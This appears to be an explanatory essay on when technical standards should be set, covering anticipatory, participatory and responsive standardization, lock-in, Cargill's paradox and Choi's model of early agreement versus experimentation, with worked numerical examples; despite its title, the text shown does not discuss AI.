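# Anticipatory and responsive standardization: when to set a technical standard, and what that means for frontier AI safety

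## What technical standards do and why their timing matters

A technical standard is an agreed way of making a product or carrying out a task, usually written as a document that anyone in the trade can follow. A committee can write a standard before the technology is on sale (anticipatory), while the first products are reaching buyers (participatory), or after practice has settled (responsive). The choice has lasting effects because a standard is hard to undo once people have bought equipment that follows it.

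*Understanding ICT Standardization* (Abdelkafi, Bekkers and colleagues, 2021), a textbook commissioned by the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, defines a standard as "a widely agreed way of doing something". *Standardization* (Grillo, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024), a review of ten years of research across several disciplines, gives a more exact definition. It defines standardizing as establishing and recording "a limited set of solutions to actual or potential coordination problems", in the expectation that many of the people concerned will use those solutions repeatedly. The word "potential" means that a standard can address a problem nobody has had yet.

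For example, an M8 bolt has a shaft 8 millimetres across and a thread that advances 1.25 millimetres with each turn. Manufacturers everywhere cut M8 threads to those figures, so a buyer can use a bolt from one shop with a nut from another, even if the two manufacturers have never heard of each other.

### Four jobs

The bolt also shows that standards serve several different purposes. *The Economics of Standardization* (Swann, 2010), a report for the British government, gives the common classification: compatibility, minimum quality, measurement and variety reduction.

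Technical standards can make products compatible. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) list the benefits: users can share information or mix components from different makers, newcomers can enter the market more cheaply, and firms can specialise in one part of a larger system. The computer industry works this way, combining parts from all over the world in a single machine. But a company that controls the interface has an advantage over others selling products that plug into it.

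A minimum-quality standard, which textbooks usually group with safety standards, might set how strong the steel in a bolt must be. Buyers cannot see whether a bolt will snap under load, so makers of weak bolts can undercut makers of strong ones until only weak bolts are left. A required minimum strength prevents this. But as Abdelkafi and colleagues point out, producers of expensive, high-quality goods may lobby for an unnecessarily high minimum because it shuts out cheaper rivals.

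Both of those jobs require the trade to agree on how to measure things, including the length of a millimetre and how to pull a bolt apart and record the force at which it breaks. Providing common ways to measure is the least visible job of standards and possibly the most useful to an inventor, because someone who makes a better bolt can prove it to a sceptical customer only if both accept the test.

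Variety reduction means limiting a product to a few standard sizes. Bolts commonly come in 6, 8, 10 and 12 millimetres, and a factory that makes four sizes makes each of them more cheaply than one that makes forty. Swann cites the opposite situation in shipping pallets, where sizes differ between countries and exporters have to move goods from one pallet to another. This cost falls hardest on poor countries with cheap, bulky exports. Reducing variety also hurts people who need a size between the standard ones, such as shoe buyers with unusual feet.

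One standard often does several of these jobs at once. Swann extended the list to eight, separating out health and safety and the environment, and adding two functions that earlier lists had left out. One is storing knowledge, since standards put the experience of a trade on paper. The other is what he calls "vision", which makes sense only if the standard comes early. In a new industry, such as his example of nanotechnology, a standard can serve as a public statement of where the industry expects to go.

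Estimates of the economic effect of standards are large but rough. Temple, Witt and Spencer, whose work Swann summarises, calculated that growth in the British catalogue of standards contributed about 13 per cent of the growth in labour productivity between 1948 and 2002. They added that standards probably act together with innovation rather than on their own. Swann cautions that counting standards lumps bolt sizes together with safety rules and computer interfaces, which affect the economy in different ways. Counting standards also doesn't reveal whether any given standard was well timed. One British analysis of survey data suggested that both rather old and rather new standards constrain innovating firms, the old ones because they tie firms to legacy systems. When King repeated the work in 2006 with newer data, some of these age effects depended on the choice of statistical model.

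### Committees, consortia and the market

Standards also differ in who makes them, and this affects how early they can appear.

Formal standards come from recognised standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the European committee CEN, and ETSI. These bodies follow published procedures that are open to interested parties and aim at consensus. This openness gives the standards authority, and governments often refer to them in their laws. The process also takes time. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2004) calls consensus standard-setting "painfully slow" when the participants prefer different outcomes.

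Companies in a hurry may instead form a consortium, an alliance that writes a specification for its own field using a simpler procedure and requiring less agreement. The DVD was developed in roughly this way. Hardware manufacturers and film studios wanted to avoid another contest like the one between VHS and Betamax video cassettes, so Sony, Toshiba, Panasonic, Warner and Columbia worked out a single format together.

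A de facto standard is a design or practice that has become common because people adopted it, without a committee having to agree on it. Adobe created the PDF document format in 1993, for example, and it spread through use. A de facto standard has already been tested in the market, unlike a committee draft, but it may leave a single firm in full control of something that everyone now needs.

A standard can move from one category to another. ISO eventually published PDF as a formal standard. HTML, the language of web pages, went through every stage. Tim Berners-Lee described it publicly in 1991, the Internet Engineering Task Force published a version, the World Wide Web Consortium took over its maintenance in 1996, and ISO adopted it in 2000. A government can also bypass this process and impose a standard by law.

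A de facto standard exists only once people have adopted it. A formal body or a consortium, however, can finish a standard before any products are on sale, as European telecommunications bodies did with much of GSM, the digital mobile telephone system.

### Why people stay with a worse technology

The timing of a standard would matter much less if users could switch technologies freely, because a poor choice would last only until somebody noticed it. Two forces make switching difficult.

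A network effect is the gain a user gets when others use the same or a compatible technology. Klemperer distinguishes direct network effects from indirect ones. Telephones have direct effects because each new subscriber is one more person to call, while games consoles have indirect effects because more owners attract more games. Both kinds depend on the installed base, the users and equipment already committed to a technology.

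The other force is the switching cost, which is whatever a user must spend or give up to move to a replacement. It includes new equipment, retraining, and testing whether the replacement works. According to Klemperer, these costs arise whenever a customer has made an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it for another.

A small calculation shows how the two combine. Gandal (2002), in *Compatibility, Standardization, and Network Effects*, gives the usual formula for a user's benefit:

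U = a + N^b

Here *a* is what the technology is worth on its own, *N* is the expected number of users, and *b*, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, is the strength of the network effect. In the following example, *b* is one half, so the network benefit is the square root of the number of users. An office uses program A, which is worth 10 on its own and has 36 users. A newer program, B, is worth 13 on its own but would have only 16 users, including this office. Switching costs 2.

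| The office's choice | Worth on its own | Network benefit | Switching cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with A | 10 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| Move to B alone | 13 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| Move to B together with all users of A | 13 | about 7 | 2 | about 18 |

B is the better program by 3, but the office would lose 2 in network benefit and pay 2 to switch, so it keeps its current program. Neither loss alone would have been enough to prevent the switch. Economists call this lock-in, which occurs when users stay with a technology because switching costs and network effects outweigh the advantage of a better alternative.

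In the last row, every user of A moves at once, and each is better off by about 2. But nobody wants to go first, so nobody moves, which Abdelkafi and colleagues call the penguin effect. Newcomers who own neither program have no switching cost. They get 17 from B and about 16 from A, so they choose B. In this example, then, lock-in is weak while plenty of new buyers are still arriving and strong once most of them have bought.

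Lock-in also gives sellers power. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) note that switching costs give a vendor power over the same buyer later, while network effects give it power over other buyers too. Abdelkafi and colleagues quote an internal Microsoft memo in which a manager wrote, about the programming interface that Windows applications rely on, that "there is a huge switching cost to using a different operating system instead".

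Economists disagree about how often lock-in preserves an inferior standard, and the usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in 1985 that the later Dvorak layout was better and that QWERTY survived because typists could not coordinate a switch. Liebowitz and Margolis replied in 1990 that the experiments favouring Dvorak were weak, and that if the layout had been clearly superior, some entrepreneur would have made money by getting typists to switch. Klemperer observes that in the 1800s there was plainly a chance that someone would later design a better layout, and that it is not clear what could have persuaded the first typists to wait for it. This seems the safer conclusion because it depends only on early users choosing for later ones without knowing what is coming, and not on whether Dvorak is better.

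### How technologies mature

What early users do not know, and when they might learn it, depends on how technologies develop. A technology's performance often follows an S-shaped curve over time.

At the bottom of the curve, progress is slow. Engineers are still working out what the technology should look like, several designs compete, and firms spend heavily on research in the hope that theirs will win. The curve then steepens as performance improves quickly, factories grow, and costs fall as producers gain experience. Near the top it flattens, because the technology is approaching physical limits and most potential buyers already have it. Firms now compete mainly on price and production. Abdelkafi and colleagues call these phases introduction, growth and maturity, followed by decline as a newer technology begins its own curve.

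Around the steep part of the curve, one design usually takes over. In the 1970s, Abernathy and Utterback named this the dominant design, meaning a set of key features that the whole market comes to treat as normal. For smartphones, it was the flat slab with a touch screen. A dominant design may not be the best one available, because it may have won through historical accident, such as an early lead that later buyers had reason to follow.

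Technologies develop less smoothly than the S-curve suggests, and a slowdown midway can look like the top. This makes the curve hard to use while a technology is young, though it is easy to draw later. A committee that wants to act "at the right point on the curve" therefore has to guess where the technology is on it.

### Early ignorance, late expense

At the bottom of the curve, change is easy because few people own anything that a new rule would make obsolete, but little is known about which design will work, what users will want or where the dangers lie. The objection to acting too soon, as Gandal puts it, is that it often means deciding without information that waiting would have supplied. Further up the curve, that information exists, but so does an installed base that makes change harder.

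Besen and Saloner (1988), in *Compatibility Standards and the Market for Telecommunications Services*, illustrate the second half of the problem with the side of the road on which people drive. Left and right are equally good, and a country with no cars could easily pick either. Once it has picked, everyone who owns a car or runs a bus line has a reason to keep the existing rule. In a national referendum, Swedes voted overwhelmingly against moving from left to right, and the country switched only in the late 1960s. Incompatible railway gauges were also hard to standardize, since each owner preferred the gauge that fitted its own rolling stock. The workers who adjusted the wheels where two gauges met also had a reason to oppose a common gauge, because their jobs depended on the mismatch.

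Driving on the left is no worse than driving on the right, but program B was better than program A. A committee that met before any office had bought A could have chosen B without making anyone switch. But at that point nobody knew that B was worth 13 and A only 10, and B may not have existed. By the time the difference was clear, 36 offices were using A.

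## Anticipatory, participatory and responsive standards

The names anticipatory, participatory and responsive come from Mostafa Hashem Sherif, an engineer at the American telephone company AT&T. *A framework for standardization in telecommunications and information technology* (Sherif, 2001) offered committees three tools for deciding when to standardize, how much detail to include and how to measure the quality of the result. Sherif used the S-curve for the timing.

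### Three places on the S-curve

Anticipatory standards belong at the bottom of the curve, before the technology is in commercial use. They define the concepts, components and tools that engineers need for trial versions. *Dimensions of Standards for Technological Innovation*, a literature review by Ho and O'Sullivan, lists three examples: ISDN, which carries voice and data over digital telephone lines; Bluetooth, a short-range radio link; and UMTS, the third generation of mobile telephony. All three come from telecommunications, where devices cannot exchange anything until their makers have agreed how. Because nobody yet knows what buyers want, the committee writing an anticipatory standard may load it with irrelevant details. The usual advice is to define the scope tightly and specify only the features needed to start a market.

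Participatory standards are developed during the steep part of the curve, while performance is still improving and knowledge of the technology is spreading. The committee works alongside the engineers building the first products. The usual example is V.90, the 1998 specification for modems that sent data over telephone lines at 56 kilobits per second. Participatory standards can encourage small, steady improvements, and they are easier to write when engineers and committee members can exchange results quickly, as the internet allows.

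Responsive standards come near the top of a technology's S-curve. The committee codifies a product that has already sold with some success, or defines the quality that buyers can now expect, and so spreads the industry's best practice. Waiting too long makes agreement difficult. In television, for example, several incompatible transmission systems were already in service, and nobody could get everyone to adopt one of them.

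The three classes describe when a committee worked, not whether the timing was good. V.90 counts as participatory, yet Open IT Strategies' blog post *Is Standardization Broken?* (2007) cites 56K modems as a case where the standard came too late and firms shipped without one. Both descriptions are right, because two incompatible designs were on sale before the committee finished. According to Farrell and Simcoe, the contest between them ended in a compromise protocol with elements of both, and there is some evidence that the contest delayed purchases. So a participatory standard can still come too late for buyers who waited because they feared choosing the losing modem.

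### Standards as "change agents"

People in computing had been making a similar distinction for a decade before 2001. *Standards as change agents in the information technology market* (Bonino and Spring, 1991) observed that standards had historically codified practices that already dominated the market. It divided information technology standards into reference, design and implementation standards, and suggested that reference standards make more sense as ways to shape future developments. A reference standard is usually a general model that engineers later fill in with detailed designs, so there is little existing practice to codify.

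*The diffusion of anticipatory standards* (Byrne and Golder, 2002) describes how the formal standards bodies of the late 1980s struggled to keep up with the computing industry and began writing standards ahead of the technology. The bodies hoped to guide the market and avoid ending up with poor de facto standards. Byrne and Golder studied one result, an ISO framework for information resource dictionaries, which are catalogues of the data an organisation holds.

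The economist Paul David, who had made the QWERTY argument ten years earlier, gave the most precise definition in 1995. He wrote that anticipatory standards are "intended to guide the emergence of new technologies", and that they therefore specify product features long before the market can signal which features users will demand. On this definition, a standard is anticipatory if it is set before anyone knows what users will demand, even if the engineering is well understood.

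A standard's designers can badly misjudge how it will be used. Farrell and Simcoe note that Bluetooth's designers conceived it as a home networking standard. Wi-Fi took that market, and people came to use Bluetooth in wireless headsets, keyboards and remote controls.

Authors differ in their labels and in what they mean by them. Egyedi and Sherif (2008), in *Standards' Dynamics Through An Innovation Lens*, call the middle class "enabling" instead of participatory. Hoel (2013), in *Paradoxes in LET standardisation*, a paper on learning technology, uses "prospective" to mean anticipatory. Carl Cargill, who worked on standards for computer companies, recognises only two approaches in *Why Standardization Efforts Fail* (2011), in which a committee either starts from existing practice or writes a "future focused" standard. In *On standards as change agents* (2011), he also stretches Bonino and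 Spring's phrase to cover any standard that a company uses to shift a market, which it could attempt at any point on the curve. The economist Jay Pil Choi's terms *ex ante* and *ex post* concern whether anyone tries several technologies before the industry agrees on one, so they are not synonyms for anticipatory and responsive.

### Timing is separate from authority and detail

Whether a committee or a market sets a standard does not determine how early it is set. *Multi-mode standardisation* (Wiegmann, de Vries and Blind, 2017) explains why committee standards seem early and market standards late. When a committee sets a standard, the parties coordinate during development, before the solution spreads. When the market decides, coordination happens as rival solutions spread and one wins. Governments can step in at either stage. But a committee can also ratify something the market settled long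 ago, as ISO did with PDF.

Binding force is also a separate matter. Committee standards are voluntary, and a government can make one compulsory at any age. Each combination of timing and force has at least one real example:

| | Voluntary | Backed by law |
|---|---|---|
| **Anticipatory** | Bluetooth, which a consortium specified before products were on sale | GSM, for which European law reserved radio frequencies before any network opened |
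| **Responsive** | PDF, which ISO published after 15 years of use | The British railway gauge, which Parliament required for new passenger lines in 1846, when most lines already used it |

The GSM entry simplifies a little. Ho and O'Sullivan treat GSM as partly anticipatory, because it defined a platform for later growth, and partly participatory, because its developers used market feedback. Some standards also fall between voluntary and binding. A European harmonised standard is voluntary, but a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching law, which is a strong reason to follow it. *Policy strategies for value-based technology standards* repeats the view that this arrangement is especially suitable for old technologies and industries. That may be sound advice, but GSM shows that governments do not always wait for a technology to grow old before backing its standards with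 law.

A third choice is how much detail to specify. A performance standard sets the result and leaves the design open, for example by requiring a car to stop within a certain distance. A solution-describing standard fixes the design, which restricts inventors more. Either kind can come early or late. But compatibility is the main reason for wanting a standard early, and many compatibility standards for information and communications systems describe solutions, because two devices have to do the same thing in the same way. Committees that set standards early therefore often have to be the most specific, even though they know the least about the market.

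### Cases that resist the definitions

Digital, Intel and Xerox published a joint specification for Ethernet, the common way of wiring office computers together, in 1980. Ethernet equipment was not yet on general sale, but engineers at Xerox had been running a version in their research centre since 1973. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, then issued a draft in 1983 and a standard in 1985, as its *OpenStand in action* recounts.

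The 1980 specification was anticipatory by David's definition, since buyers had not yet been able to show what they wanted. Firms were selling Ethernet cards by 1985, which makes the IEEE standard participatory, although Jain (2012), who studied the committees behind it, treats their specifications as anticipatory. Years of laboratory work did not make the 1980 specification any less anticipatory, but they meant that it relied on guesses about customers much more than on guesses about whether the network would work.

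A standard can also ratify a single firm's product. PDF fits the responsive class by date, but ISO codified Adobe's practice and considered no other company's design. A standard for a younger product is harder to classify. Sun Microsystems released the programming language Java in 1995 and within a few years submitted it first to a joint committee of ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, and then to another standards organisation, Ecma International. Sun withdrew it both times. Cargill attributes the first withdrawal to a misunderstanding about maintenance (the procedure for changing a standard after publication) and the second to a disagreement over intellectual property. Many programmers were using Java by then, so the standard would not have been anticipatory. But Sun was still changing the language, so a responsive standard would have had little settled practice to record. Participatory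 is the closest fit, even though Sun was the only participant whose design was under discussion.

Later editions of old standards are harder to classify. When IEEE works on a faster Ethernet, there may be no equipment on sale at the new speed, but millions of people own cables and machines that follow the earlier editions. The S-curve can accommodate this if each new technology gets its own curve, starting while the old one is still in service. Ho and O'Sullivan add that a large system contains many components, each with its own life cycle. A mobile telephone network might combine a mature switching technology with a radio link that nobody has yet sold. A standard's date is therefore little help in judging whether it came early or late unless it is clear which part of the system the standard covers.

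ISO 9001 has no S-curve, because it sets out how an organisation should manage the quality of its work, and there is no device whose performance could level off. West writes in *Baselines for Change* (2006), a column on the ISO 9000 family of quality standards, that standards normally follow development and seldom lead it. ISO 9001 fits this pattern, since ISO drew on British and military quality standards already in use when it published the first edition in 1987. So it is responsive, although wide use is a weaker test of a management procedure than of a physical part. If a popular bolt is weak, bolts snap and people notice. When many organisations follow a management procedure, this shows that they can follow it, but someone still has to check whether their products are any better.

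### Three questions

The classes are easier to apply with three questions in place of a guess about the shape of the curve.

1. Does the technology exist in use?
2. Do competing designs exist?
3. Are users already committed?

A practice has to be routine among people other than its developers to count as "in use". Simon Grant worked on InLOC, a European project to create a common format for describing learning outcomes and competences. His *A new (for me) understanding of standardization* (Cetis, 2013) explains that when a practice already exists, a committee can look at what people do and promote the best of it. InLOC was an anticipatory standard, and people were not yet doing closely related things. They were publishing many documents about knowledge and skills, which is evidence of interest but not of use.

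A standard is anticipatory if the technology is not in use, participatory if it is in use but most of its eventual buyers have not yet bought it, and responsive once most users have committed themselves. The question about competing designs shows whether the committee has to choose between rivals, merge them, or write down the one that won, but it does not determine the class.

| Standard | In use? | Competing designs? | Users committed? | Class |
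|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet specification, 1980 | Only inside Xerox | Yes | Hardly any | Anticipatory |
| V.90 modems, 1998 | Yes | Two | Some | Participatory |
| PDF at ISO, 2008 | Yes | None before the committee | Most | Responsive |
| A new, faster Ethernet | Not at the new speed | Often | Yes, to older editions | Anticipatory, with an installed base |
| Television transmission | Yes | Several | Yes, to different systems | Responsive, and too late for a single standard |

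The two mixed rows are the most useful because a single label would hide the difficulty. Designers of a faster Ethernet face both the uncertainty of an early standard and the switching costs of a late one.

A committee does not have to stop because the technology is not yet in use. Hoel describes a Catch-22 in committees, where some members say that nobody should standardize anything before an implementation exists, and others reply that nobody can implement anything before there is a specification. He regards much of this as positioning between rival organisations, though he accepts the resulting delays are real. Sherif's account of anticipatory standards offers a way out, because their purpose in that account is to make trial versions possible. The committee can publish enough for engineers to build something, then learn from what they build.

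### Cargill's paradox

In 1989 Cargill put forward an argument that seems to rule out good timing altogether. It runs as follows, in the passage that Hoel quotes:

1. A standard is, by definition, reasonably unchanging.
2. People should therefore standardize an architecture, meaning the overall design of a system, only when it has stopped changing.
3. But "when an architecture is no longer subject to change, it is dead".

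It follows that only obsolete architectures are fit to be standardized. If this were right, anticipatory and participatory standards would always be mistakes, and responsive standards would be pointless.

The last step is too strong for some technologies. The M8 thread has not changed for decades, and factories still cut it in large numbers. The step is more plausible in computing, where users usually leave a design that nobody is improving for one that is still being developed.

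The first premise is false. Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer who works with standards consortia, argues in *Standards, the Constitution and (Im)mutability* (2004) that the idea of a standard does not require a fixed reference point. Ethernet, which IEEE has been extending since 1985, supports his argument. Jain describes how IEEE committee members keep imagining, approving and incorporating changes while preserving the standard's identity.

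Cargill did write "reasonably" unchanging, and each edition must stay fixed long enough for manufacturers to build to it. But this weaker premise does not support his second step, because an edition that will last five years needs an architecture that is stable for about five years, not one that has permanently stopped changing.

Even a standard that never changes fixes only part of a technology. In ACM Queue's *Time and Place for Standards*, Rob Gingell, then chief engineer at Sun, described a standard as a point of sameness that allows difference and invention elsewhere. Coyle (2005), in *Standards in a Time of Constant Change*, similarly writes of an area of certainty around which change can happen. The M8 standard, for example, fixes the thread but leaves a manufacturer free to try a new alloy or head shape.

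A committee would also find it hard to follow Cargill's advice to wait. Dokko, Nigam and Rosenkopf (2012) point out that standards bodies and consortia keep debating and negotiating long after a dominant design has won, so a committee that waited for the arguments to end might never start.

The remaining part of the paradox is that changing a standard imposes costs on everyone who built to the previous edition. IEEE has kept these costs down for Ethernet by letting much of the newer equipment run at older speeds, so an office can replace one machine without replacing them all.

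## The trade-off between early compatibility and later knowledge

Users who agree on a technology early can work together from the start, but they have to choose before anyone knows which technology is better. *Standardization and Experimentation* (Choi 1994; final version published 1996) captures both sides of this trade-off in one small model.

Choi starts from two cases in telecommunications. The planners of ISDN, the digital telephone service, worked from the beginning on how everything would connect. Vendors of local area networks, which link the computers in a building, sold incompatible products first, and standards followed as people learned the merits of each. Choi then models when each approach is better.

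### Two users, two technologies, two periods

Two users each need a technology in two successive periods. They can choose A or B, which are incompatible. Each technology has a value of its own, which stays the same in both periods and which nobody knows until someone has used it. Until then A and B look equally attractive, with an average value of *m*. Three other quantities matter:

- Δ is what each user gains in a period when both use the same technology.
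- *s* is the switching cost per user.
- δ is the weight that users put on the second period, from 0 for people who ignore the future to 1 for people who care about both periods equally.

The users meet before the first period and settle on one of two plans.

Under *ex ante* standardization, they agree at once. Both take the same technology, say A, and each expects *m* + Δ in each period. The plan is worth this much to each user:

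V_S = (1 + δ)(m + Δ)

Choi assumes switching is so expensive that the pair will keep A even if it disappoints, since B is untried and might be no better.

Under the other plan, one user takes A and the other takes B. Each expects *m* in the first period and gets no compatibility benefit. By the end of the period both users know what A and B are worth, and each decides alone whether to switch. If A proves better, the user of B can keep it or pay *s* to get A and the compatibility benefit Δ. Switching is worthwhile if A is better than B by more than *s* − Δ. If the gap is smaller, the two users remain incompatible. If the user of B switches, the two have reached *ex post* standardization.

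The model also applies to firms that are still developing a technology. For them, agreeing at once means developing it jointly, as Sony and Philips did with the compact disc. Trying both means working separately, as when Philips developed the Digital Compact Cassette and Sony developed the incompatible MiniDisc.

### What a trial is worth

In the simplest version of Choi's model, each technology has either a high value (v_H) or a low value (v_L), with equal probability. The correlation between the two technologies' values is ρ. At ρ = 1 the values are always the same, at ρ = 0 they are independent, and at ρ = −1 one is high exactly when the other is low.

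In the second period, the users who tried both are either better or worse off than they would have been after agreeing at once:

| What the trial shows | Probability | Average advantage per user of having tried both |
|---|---|---|
| Both good or both bad | (1+ρ)/2 | −Δ |
| One good, one bad | (1−ρ)/2 | (v_H − v_L − s)/2 |

If the values are the same, nobody switches, and each user goes without the compatibility benefit for a second period. If the values differ, the user with the bad technology moves to the good one. Both users then have compatibility and the good technology, whereas a pair that agreed at once would have chosen the good technology only half the time. The average gain per user is (v_H − v_L)/2. The user who switches pays *s*, an average of *s*/2 per user.

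Multiplying each row by its probability and by δ, and subtracting the Δ that both users lost in the first period, gives Choi's result. V_E is the value of trying both:

V_E − V_S = −Δ[1 + δ(1+ρ)/2] + δ(1−ρ)/4 · (v_H − v_L − s)

When the answer is positive, the users should experiment. The formula holds under three conditions.

1. Δ ≤ s. Otherwise a user might switch for the sake of compatibility alone.
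2. v_H − v_L ≥ s − Δ. Otherwise the user with the bad technology would not bother to switch.
3. (1−ρ)/2 · (v_H − v_L) ≤ s. After agreeing on A and finding it bad, the users would have a chance of (1−ρ)/2 that B is good. This condition makes the gamble not worth the cost of switching.

Suppose the good technology is worth 10 more than the bad one, the switching cost is 5, and both periods count equally (δ = 1). With independent technologies and Δ = 0.5, trying both lowers each user's payoff by 0.5 in the first period. In the second period there is an even chance of a tie, which would lower it by another 0.5, or 0.25 on average. The expected gain from finding the better technology is a quarter of 10 − 5, or 1.25. The net gain is 0.50, so the users should experiment.

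| Compatibility benefit (Δ) | Correlation (ρ) | V_E − V_S | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.50 | Try both |
| about 0.83 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | Agree at once |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | Agree at once |

Doubling the compatibility benefit reverses the decision. Raising the correlation to one half also reverses it, because two similar technologies will probably turn out alike and the trial will have taught the users little. In *The Changing Economics of Technological Learning*, Cowan and Foray (1995) similarly suggest that governments wanting to keep several technologies alive should support the ones that are furthest apart, since losing one of two near-identical designs does little harm.

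Greater uncertainty, by contrast, makes a trial more worthwhile. In the last row of the table, widening the gap between a good technology and a bad one from 10 to 14 changes the result from −0.25 to +0.25. A trial lets users keep a technology that turns out well and drop one that turns out badly, so they gain more when the gap is wider. Users who care little about the second period should never experiment, because a trial's losses come first and its benefits later.

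Choi expects experimenting to become more attractive as the correlation falls, but this depends on the third condition. He writes that the assumption behind it is not crucial to his main results and that he could drop it. Without it, though, the effect of correlation can reverse. With a gap of 10 and a switching cost of 5, the condition holds only when ρ is 0 or more. At ρ = −1, anyone who tries A also learns what B is worth. Users who agree on A and find it bad can then move to B together, knowing that it is good. Each has an even chance of paying 5. If they experiment instead, one of the two always pays 5, so the average cost is the same. Experimenting then has no advantage, and the users still lose Δ in the first period. So technologies that are somewhat unrelated are the best candidates for a trial, at least at these costs.

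### Why too few users converge after a trial

In the table's examples, the user with the worse technology always switches when there is something to gain, but this can fail with other values. Suppose Δ is 1, *s* is 5, and the trial shows that A is better than B by 3.5. By switching, the user of B would gain 3.5 in quality and 1 in compatibility, but the switching cost of 5 would leave a net loss of 0.5, so this user stays with B.

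But the user of A would also have gained 1, because compatibility works both ways. Together, the two users would have gained 3.5 + 1 + 1 and paid 5. They would have been 0.5 better off, even though the switch isn't worthwhile for the person who has to make it.

In general, a user switches if the gap is more than *s* − Δ, and the pair benefits from the switch if the gap is more than *s* − 2Δ. In this example, the thresholds are 4 and 3. If the gap is between them, the users stay incompatible although converging would be better for them as a pair. This is Choi's second proposition, and it means trials lead to a common standard less often than they should.

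The user of A could fix this by paying the other user something between 0.5 and 1 to switch. Choi rules such payments out, citing the economist Gabel's observation that they are much more common in economics journals than in industry. This seems fair for large groups, where it is hard to work out who owes what to whom, though two firms might manage it. Choi also assumes that each user decides alone, but he says a committee could make the decision at this stage without changing the conclusion, as long as private and joint interests still differ.

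When compatibility is worth more than switching costs (Δ > *s*) and A and B are close in value, each user would switch if the other stayed, but would rather be the one who stays. Choi compares this to a game of chicken. The users may converge on the worse technology because its user held out for longer. They may also remain incompatible, either because both stay or because both switch, each paying *s* to adopt the other's old technology.

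### Why users then agree too early

People who foresee that they may not converge after experimenting will value experimenting less, so they will sometimes agree at the first meeting even though a trial followed by sensible switching would have been better. Choi's third proposition is that users therefore choose early standardization too often.

An example needs more than two possible values per technology. Keep Δ = 1, *s* = 5 and δ = 1, and suppose there are three possible outcomes:

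- a 40 per cent chance that both technologies are worth 0
- a 10 per cent chance that one is worth 42 and the other 0
- a 50 per cent chance that one is worth 42 and the other 45.5

Each plan gives a user 2*m* over the two periods from the technologies themselves, plus the following.

| Plan | Extra value per user |
|---|---|
| Agree at once | 2.00 |
| Try both, each user deciding alone whether to switch | 1.95 |
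| Try both, switching whenever the pair gains | 2.075 |

After a trial, a user whose technology is worth 0 will switch to one worth 42. The pair gains 42 + 2 − 5 = 39, and because this happens a tenth of the time, each user gains 1.95 on average. When the gap is 3.5, nobody switches, and the pair misses the gain of 0.5 from the earlier example. Each user loses 0.125 on average as a result, which is small but enough to make agreeing at once the better choice for users who know that they will not cooperate later.

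The two-value case can't produce this pattern. When one technology is good and the other bad, the user with the bad one switches anyway, so a planner acting for the pair would change nothing. The planner and the users can disagree only when the values are the same and 2Δ is more than *s*, in which case the planner would have one user switch purely for compatibility. But under the third condition, the average gain from picking the better technology is at most *s*/2, the switching cost averaged over the two users. Experimenting is then worse than agreeing at once by at least Δ, even with a planner in charge.

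In the model, the error always goes in the same direction, but Choi's proposition doesn't give its size. In the example above, each user loses 0.075, and the error matters only because the two plans were nearly equal. If one plan is much better than the other, users will choose it despite the problem with switching. Choi adds that if the first to adopt a technology gets a larger share of the compatibility benefit, people will converge more slowly, and early agreement will become even more attractive.

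An industry that had no standard in its early years may therefore have chosen to experiment, and Choi warns against treating the lack of a standard as a failure. An industry that did agree early may only have feared that it could not agree later. An early standard also tends to look good in hindsight, because nobody finds out what the rejected technology would have been worth. Choi makes this point against Lifchus, who compared ISDN with local area networks in 1986 and recommended early standardization. The problems caused by incompatible networks were visible, while the main drawback of a planned standard would be that it kept a better technology from being built.

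### When one trial is not enough

Choi assumes that a single period of use shows exactly what a technology is worth. He accepts that real trials may give unclear results, in which case users would also have to decide when to stop experimenting. Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino (2025), in *Learning When to Quit*, have since built an empirical model of experimentation in standards development.

A trial that is right four times out of five can still be worse than no trial. Suppose that in the example worth +0.50, the trial points to the wrong technology 20% of the time when the technologies differ. The users will still follow it, because it is usually right. The pair gains 6 by converging when the trial is right, but loses 14 when it is wrong, because one user pays to give up a good technology for a bad one. The average gain falls from 6 to 2, and the value of experimenting falls from +0.50 to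 −0.50.

More trials would help, but it isn't always clear when to stop. Robin Cowan's doctoral thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse* (1987), models a central authority that picks one technology to use in each period. Nobody knows the technologies' merits at first, and each improves with use. The authority does better than a market in which each user decides alone. But one technology still takes over completely in the end, and the authority can't guarantee that it will be the best one. A good technology may do badly in its first few uses, which gives the authority a reason to switch to the other. The other then improves, and the authority stops learning about the one it abandoned.

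Cowan's simulations suggest that the more competing technologies improve with use, the sooner one takes over and the more likely it is to be inferior. This complicates Choi's trade-off, because learning by using is also the reason to run a trial.

Cowan's case study is the light water reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant and dominates nuclear power around the world. He thought there was mounting evidence that it was inferior to other designs. According to Cowan and Foray, delegates at the first international conference on nuclear power, in Geneva in 1955, discussed about 100 types of reactor, and three years later about 12 remained. When the US Navy wanted a nuclear submarine, it narrowed six designs to two after initial experiments, tried each of the two once, and spent the next decade developing only one of them. This is close to Choi's model, in which each technology is tried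 once before convergence. But one trial of each design probably didn't show which was better, because a first reactor reveals little about what a design could become after ten years of work.

Choi also limits the users to two technologies. If four independent technologies each have an even chance of being good, the chance that at least one is good is 15 in 16, against 3 in 4 with only two. Gaynor and Bradner (2001), in *The Real Options Approach to Standardization*, argue for many parallel experiments on these grounds. They compare a proposed standard to a financial option, which gives its holder "the right, but not the obligation" to buy something later. An option limits the holder's loss to its price and leaves the possible gain open, so it is worth more when the future is uncertain. They were writing about internet protocols, where many people can try a new application without disturbing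 the rest of the network. In Choi's model, by contrast, each extra technology adds a user who lacks compatibility and may have to switch.

### Learning without using

Each trial in the model sacrifices compatibility, because the only way to learn about a technology is to use it in place of a compatible one. Cowan and Foray call this "on-line" learning, a by-product of ordinary work, and contrast it with "off-line" learning in laboratories and experiments. Off-line learning is cheaper when computers can simulate the product. Their example is car makers, who can test how a car body deforms at different speeds without crashing a car.

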